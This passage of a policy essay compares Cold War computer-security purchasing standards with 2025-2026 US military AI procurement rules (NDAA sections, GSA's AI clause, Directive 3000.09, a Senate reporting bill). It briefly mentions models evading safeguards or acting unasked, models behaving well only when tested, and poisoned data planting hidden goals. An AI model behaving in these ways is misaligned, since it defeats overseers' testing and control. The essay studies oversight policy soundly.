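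Even so, the C2 policy had more success than the higher classes. Evaluations rose after the deadline, with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, most at C2 or B1. Most major manufacturers put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so a government office could hardly avoid buying an evaluated system. The features C2 required are now common in civilian products. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway, but that seems likely for basic ones such as individual logins.

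Civilian customers did not want the mandatory controls of B1 and above. Banks, for instance, worried more about someone altering an account than reading it, and had no equivalent of military clearances. The controls were awkward even for military users. Lipner recalled that to answer a Secret email, a user logged in at Top Secret had to log out and log back in at the lower level, or make an exception that weakened the protection.

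A rating could also mean little in practice. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, explains that the book's rating classes were explicitly for standalone computers. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT still applied only to machines that were off the network and had their floppy drives disabled, and hardly anyone wanted to use a computer like that.

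### The Common Criteria

The American center accepted only American manufacturers, and other countries set up their own schemes in response. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. In the late 1990s governments agreed on a replacement, the Common Criteria, and by 2015 seventeen countries were conducting evaluations and another nine accepted their results. This partly solved the problem of the small market, because one evaluation now counted in many countries.

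But the new scheme still required extensive documentation. Around the same time, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and it became clear that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. The evaluations had been independent and thorough, but they had examined the wrong things. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited itself to testing particular features.

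Lipner thinks that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it drew researchers and manufacturers into work that customers never used. He later created Microsoft's process for building security into its software. Microsoft had made security a priority in 2002, after computer worms embarrassed it in front of ordinary customers, and had halted much of its Windows development for weeks while engineers looked for flaws. Commercial pressure gave security staff power over the product, which the military's standard had rarely done.

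### Certifying the contractors themselves

The Pentagon's current cybersecurity program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers the networks on which contractors keep sensitive military information, not the products they sell. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold such information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but for years the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the rules, including basic ones on passwords.

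A company's own assessment can be far off. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, but an outside consultant later put the score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its report, and did so only after it had received a subpoena. It settled with the Justice Department in March 2025 for $4.6 million.

On November 10, 2025, the Pentagon began to phase CMMC into its contracts over three years. In the first year, most contracts still accepted a self-assessment, though officials could demand an outside one. From November 2026, many contracts involving sensitive information would normally require an outside assessment. This gives security staff at these companies a strong argument, because a company that fails can't win the contract. But tens of thousands of companies will need an assessment. If assessors can't keep up, the Pentagon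 will face the same pressure to grant exceptions that the Navy faced in 1992.

### When a purchasing standard gives specialists influence

A standard helps specialists inside a company only if the company loses sales when it ignores them. That requires an important customer that refuses products that fail the standard. Even sensible waivers undermine this, because manufacturers learn that the requirement is optional. But the military can't simply ban waivers, because it sometimes needs a machine that no compliant supplier makes. It does better to set a requirement that several suppliers can meet soon, such as C2 for mainframes.

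Tests must finish while the product is still worth buying. Someone other than the supplier must run them, as MORSECORP's score shows, and they must reveal how the product behaves under attack and in actual use.

Civilian demand probably matters most, because it can make up for a small military market. DEC could have spread the cost of a feature that banks and universities also wanted across every VAX it sold, but it had to recover the cost of A1 from a few government offices. A standard gives specialists the most influence when it requires something that other customers will use once it exists.

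### Where AI models differ

AI suppliers are in a better position than DEC was on civilian demand, because hospitals and banks also want models that make fewer errors and resist manipulation. Making a model more reliable for the military could therefore improve it for everyone, though this is less likely if the supplier trains a separate military version. Most AI suppliers would have little incentive to meet a standard that only the military wanted, because they earn so little from the military.

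AI companies replace their models within months, so several generations would pass before an evaluation as slow as Blacker's was finished. But a computer can put thousands of test questions to a model in a day, whereas the Orange Book's evaluators had to read designs and source code. Testers could repeat these tests for each new version if the supplier gave them access in time.

Setting a standard for AI models is harder. The Orange Book could state a precise rule about who may read which file, and engineers could try to prove that a design obeyed it. Nobody can write a comparable rule for good judgment about a possible target, or read a model's weights the way an evaluator reads source code. A model that passes every test may still fail in a case that no tester thought of.

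The AI case also differs because the Pentagon and security engineers both wanted computers that enforced the Pentagon's rules on its own users, whereas AI safety staff sometimes want a model to refuse the customer. The Orange Book is therefore a reasonable guide to how the military might buy accuracy or protection against hackers, but it gives little reason to expect the military to pay a supplier to build limits on what the military itself may do.

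## Military purchasing rules for AI in 2025 and 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy. The 2026 version became law on December 18, 2025, and requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models and to write security rules for the companies that supply them. The White House and GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency, have also written AI purchasing rules. As with the Orange Book, such rules help specialists inside a supplier only if the supplier loses a sale when its product fails a test.

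### Reliability requirements and use limits

A reliability requirement serves the military's interest in a model that makes few errors and resists attackers. A use limit restricts what the military may do with the model, however well it works. People often confuse the two because they call both "safety" or "guardrails".

Suppose an agency wants a model to identify everyone at a protest from phone location records. Under a reliability requirement, the model would have to name the right people, whereas a use limit on domestic surveillance would forbid the job. The use limit would matter more as the model became more accurate.

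Hegseth's idea of responsible AI leans toward reliability. Lawfare reports that in January 2026 he described "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" as a core part of responsible AI. That month he also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which removes the limits suppliers set on how their AI is used.

The table shows what the main rules cover, who does the checking, and what follows if a model or its supplier falls short.

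| Rule | What it covers | Who checks | Result of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 NDAA, section 1533 | Performance, documentation, ethics and security of major AI systems | The Pentagon | No stated penalty |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Suppliers' protection against theft and tampering | For the Pentagon to decide | Possible loss of contracts, once the rules exist |
| White House guidance | High-impact uses of AI, except in national security systems | The agency using the AI | The agency must stop the use or waive the rule |
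| GSA contract clause | Bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses | The government | Suspension or termination |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Military testers and senior officials | No approval, unless officials waive the review |

### The 2026 defense law

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets out the broadest testing duty. A team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write a framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Assessments are supposed to be stricter for riskier uses. The secretary must then assess every "major" AI system.

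The timetable is slow compared with the technology. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the assessments by January 1, 2028. Claude reached military users through Palantir in late 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon had used it in a war and replaced it. A model adopted today and replaced as quickly could leave service without anyone assessing it under the framework.

A system also counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That threshold makes sense for finding widely used systems, but it means Congress did not require an assessment of a model that 50 analysts use to propose bombing targets. Their use of it could do far more damage than 5,000 clerks using a model to draft memos.

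Section 1533 states no penalty for a model that does badly. The secretary must brief Congress after each stage, so a poor result might be embarrassing, but the Pentagon can keep using the model. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, correctly describes the assessments as mandatory, but the section doesn't require a model to pass them. A safety researcher at a supplier can warn an executive that the Pentagon will test the model, but can't yet say that the company would lose the contract if the model failed.

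The section allows for limits on how AI is used, since the framework must cover compliance with ethical principles and the team must set up a process for approving individual uses. The Pentagon will decide what those principles require. Lawfare warns that the framework may be less safety-oriented in practice than in its text.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers. The rules must protect AI systems from theft, tampering and poisoned training data, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). For the most capable models, the strictest rules should give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* says the Pentagon must add these rules to its purchasing regulations and its cybersecurity certification program. Security staff at AI suppliers could then cite the program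 when they argue for security measures, as their counterparts at other contractors already can.

This could help some safety staff as well as conventional security engineers. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that an attacker who made a military model misaligned could cause a loss of control. A team that looks for hidden goals in a model, whether or not someone planted them, would help detect such an attack.

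Congress required a progress report after 180 days but set no deadline for finishing the security rules. It also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down. The section covers any company with "a contract or other agreement", but prototype agreements are exempt from many purchasing regulations, so the Pentagon may have to write the security terms into them separately.

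Americans for Responsible Innovation says it advocated directly for the security provision, arguing that purchasing requirements give vendors a market incentive to design for security from the start.

Congress has written a stricter rule for some foreign AI. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, summarizes a ban on Pentagon use of AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and from several hostile countries, with waivers only case by case. The ban depends on where a model comes from, which is much easier to establish than whether it is safe.

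These duties are in a statute, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can't waive them as it can other requirements that slow the delivery of AI. But the Pentagon will write the detailed tests itself, and the board may be able to waive those.

### White House guidance

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it does not cover AI on the military's classified networks.

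Later White House rules focus on political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In December the budget office issued guidance requiring contractors to document and disclose more about their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Safety staff may end up doing much of that paperwork, but a politically neutral model can still fabricate military information, such as the location of an enemy battery.

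### The GSA contract clause

GSA turned the guidance into a contract clause. The first draft, published in March 2026, strengthened reliability requirements while removing limits on use. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the supplier. The contractor had to provide tools for running these tests automatically and report within seven days any change that materially weakened the model's guardrails or made its answers less truthful.

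The same draft gave the government a license to use the model for "any lawful Government purpose". It added that the model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

In the protest example, the government could have tested whether the model identified the right people, and the supplier would have had to tell the government if an update made the model worse at this. But if the job was lawful, the supplier could not have had the model refuse it under company policy. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a model trained to refuse such jobs might have kept doing so, but the supplier probably could not have used a separate classifier to enforce the same policy.

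GSA backed down after strong objections from industry. Its June draft limited the license to the purposes of the particular contract, Crowell & Moring report. The draft also removed the ban on policy-based refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

GSA therefore gave the suppliers roughly what Anthropic had failed to get from the Pentagon. Many companies objected at the same time, through a public comment process, and the military was not waiting for the software. The companies also had commercial reasons to resist a sweeping license. The PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and better protection for contractors' intellectual property. Suppliers may find it easier to defend a use limit as part of their property rights than as a matter of conscience.

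GSA announced the final clause in late September, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply immediately and later replace through formal rulemaking. The government kept its right to run automated tests, including tests for "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government". The supplier must still report weakened guardrails within seven days.

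That duty to report is the most useful term for safety staff. To comply, a company has to measure how strong its guardrails are before and after every update, and an executive who skipped this would risk a breach of contract. However, the supplier does not have to restore the guardrails, and it makes the initial judgment about whether a change is "material".

The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time". Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the performance problem. The broader power lets officials react quickly to a dangerous fault, but they could also suspend a model for refusing too many requests. The clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a supplier can't enforce a usage policy that contradicts it.

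The financial penalty is small. If the government terminates an order because of the supplier's failings, the supplier owes at most 25 percent of the order's value toward the cost of removing the model. For an order priced at $1, like Anthropic's 2025 offer of Claude, the cap would be 25 cents. Losing future business would hurt a supplier much more.

The clause applies to purchases under GSA contracts, which military offices can use, but it does not automatically apply to the Pentagon's own prototype agreements. It therefore covers little of the classified work where errors could be deadliest.

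### Who lobbied over the clause

GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule over the summer. Palantir asked the agency to withdraw it entirely, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir argued that GSA lacked the authority to issue such a rule, and that a company that runs a platform cannot answer for models built by others. The second argument has some force, because Palantir did not train Claude and could not inspect its reasoning the way Anthropic can. But Palantir chose the models it sold, and if neither it nor the developer is responsible for their behavior, the government cannot hold anyone accountable.

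Nvidia and Microsoft objected to the draft's treatment of open models, whose publishers may never see government data. Nvidia attached a July letter defending open models that OpenAI, Google, Meta and more than 200 other companies had signed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, complained that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make a developer disclose its intermediate steps. GSA's final clause exempts fully open models from its rules on foreign control and places duties only on subcontractors that handle government data.

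These companies, including Palantir, which depends heavily on government sales, criticized a government proposal under their own names. Dependence on public money evidently did not stop them from opposing a purchasing rule they expected to be expensive. But the prediction that such dependence makes companies quieter is about their support for safety rules, and a company may speak up to protect its profits and still keep quiet about surveillance.

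### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, contains both kinds of requirement. To ensure reliability, the military must verify and test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review it before development and again before it enters service. The directive also requires "appropriate" human judgment, which is closer to a use limit, though a loose one.

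A weapon that fails its tests should not get approval, the strictest consequence in any of these rules. But officials can waive the review in urgent cases. Congress was concerned enough about these waivers to address them in the 2026 NDAA, in a provision that LawAI lists among the law's most notable on AI.

The directive gives a model's developer no part in the decision. If a company's researchers thought its model was too unreliable for a weapon, they could tell the Pentagon's testers, who would be free to disagree. The directive also concerns weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to a language model that only suggests targets to an officer. Most reported military use of Claude was of that kind.

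In her July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren asked how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information and how it decides which level of human judgment is "appropriate". She also asked whether it planned to change the directive. Hegseth could answer the first two questions in general terms without revealing anything about any operation.

### Bills and letters in Congress

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large AI contractors report regularly to the Pentagon. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), a contractor would have to disclose who can access its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any attempt to steal or sabotage them. It would also have to report cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without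 being asked.

The company would have to report a serious security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and a dangerous weakness or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

The bill would give safety staff more support than any rule now in force. They already test whether models evade safeguards, and the bill would require the company to report the material problems they find. An executive who hid one would risk making a false certification to the government. But a company could delay a report by taking its time to decide whether a problem is material, and reporting a problem would not oblige the company to fix it. The guidance in the bill would be voluntary.

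The bill would cover contractors with AI deals worth at least $100 million. OpenAI's 2025 agreement qualifies if regulators count its maximum value, but falls far short if they count only the money the Pentagon committed at signing. Congress would need to specify which figure counts, or the main suppliers could argue that the law did not apply to them.

The sponsors also seem to want somewhat different things. Banks emphasized foreign theft and insider threats, while Gillibrand warned of "catastrophic consequences" from deploying AI without guardrails. This difference may help the bill pass, because a senator with little interest in AI safety can still vote for it to protect American secrets. It may also lead the Pentagon to enforce the requirement for security reports more strictly than the requirement for reports on a model's behavior.

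Another opportunity is the 2027 NDAA, for which the House and Senate wrote separate bills, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. Incident reports can reveal patterns that no single unit would notice, but they arrive after something has gone wrong, and faster deployment leaves less time to find problems beforehand. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate keener on making the Pentagon report to Congress.

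On October 6, while the House and Senate were still reconciling their bills, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supported longer contracts and opposed limits on contractors' stock buybacks. It also opposed giving the government broad default rights over everything a contractor delivers. Such rights could make it easier for the Pentagon to have someone other than the supplier examine a product, though it is unclear how they would apply to a model that a company rents out through the cloud.

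Two weeks later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In early December, lawmakers were still deciding what to include on chip exports and other issues, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

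Six Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, also sent letters with nine questions to suppliers including OpenAI, Amazon and xAI (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They asked whether the companies had trained or tested their models for lethal autonomous warfare, and whether their contracts contained enforceable protections against unlawful mass surveillance. The senators complained that Hegseth's AI strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance and disregarded meaningful testing.

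The most practical question was whether engineers with security clearances could report misuse to company leaders who lack them. If they can't, an engineer could see the military cross one of the company's red lines and have nobody to tell. With the Pentagon's agreement, a company could set up a channel for these reports, for instance by giving one senior safety official a clearance and the authority to act.

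Warren asked the Pentagon for the full terms of its May 2026 agreements with eight companies, including whether it had offered any of them terms that it refused Anthropic. She also asked how it compares the accuracy of different models. She noted that the Pentagon's evidence of success was how much the tools were used, with 1.3 million employees producing tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures don't measure how many of the answers were right. Recipients of the senators' letters don't have to reply, and Warren wrote that by July the Pentagon had given Congress no real details of the contracts despite earlier requests.

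### Company tests and military safety engineering

Any of these rules could fail if the government relies on suppliers to define a good test. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies are replacing established safety engineering with weaker methods of their own, a practice it calls "safety revisionism".

Safety engineers start with a particular use and ask how the system could fail, how often, and how many people it would hurt. They compare the result with a risk threshold, above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, likewise requires engineers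 to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest.

AI companies use some of the same words differently. To them, "safety" often means that a model follows its developer's intentions or lacks some dangerous ability. Tests for these properties can be useful, but they do not show how often the model will fail in a command post. Suppose a model classifies 99 percent of buildings correctly in a test. If an army uses it on 5,000 buildings with the same accuracy, it will misclassify about 50. The test score does not show whether those 50 are empty sheds or schools, or whether an officer would notice the errors in time.

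Khlaaf and West also object to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now do both, and justify accepting more danger by pointing to an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They think this will weaken the military it is supposed to strengthen, because adversaries will exploit unreliable systems.

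The opposing view is that frontier companies understand these risks best. They can study a model before its release and read the reasoning behind its answers. They have also found kinds of failure that MIL-STD-882 was not written for, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so engineers can't list all its hazards in advance as they can for a brake or a reactor valve.

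But the companies' knowledge is incomplete. Anthropic knew how Claude tended to fail in general, but not how it had performed in the war. The military knew how Claude had been used but depended on outsiders to understand the model. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that this dependence gets worse when the military licenses systems such as Maven, because it then has less reason to develop its own expertise.

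Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also complicates Khlaaf and West's argument, because the supplier wanted the stricter limit. They could reply that Anthropic still supplied Claude for work that reportedly included identifying targets, without publishing an error rate for that work, and that one company's caution cannot replace a standard.

The claim that company tests are displacing military ones is only partly convincing. MIL-STD-882 and the directive on autonomous weapons apply whatever tests companies run. The Pentagon weakened its testing by cutting its testing staff and relying on vendors to monitor themselves. If company evaluations fill the gap, the Pentagon is at least as responsible as the companies.

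Khlaaf and West are right about the decision on how many wrongly chosen targets are acceptable. Knowing how a model fails doesn't entitle a company to make that decision, any more than an aircraft maker decides how many crashes passengers should tolerate. The Pentagon shouldn't make it alone either, since Starr thought military organizations were inclined to put the regime's survival above individuals' safety.

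Section 1533 could support a better division of labor between suppliers and government testers. It requires the Pentagon to match its tests to the risk of each use and allows the Pentagon to rely on other government agencies' assessments. The Pentagon could set a maximum error rate for each serious use and show it to Congress at the required briefing. Suppliers would disclose the failures they knew about, and government testers would measure the rest. If a model exceeded the limit, the company's safety staff could then tell an executive before a sale.
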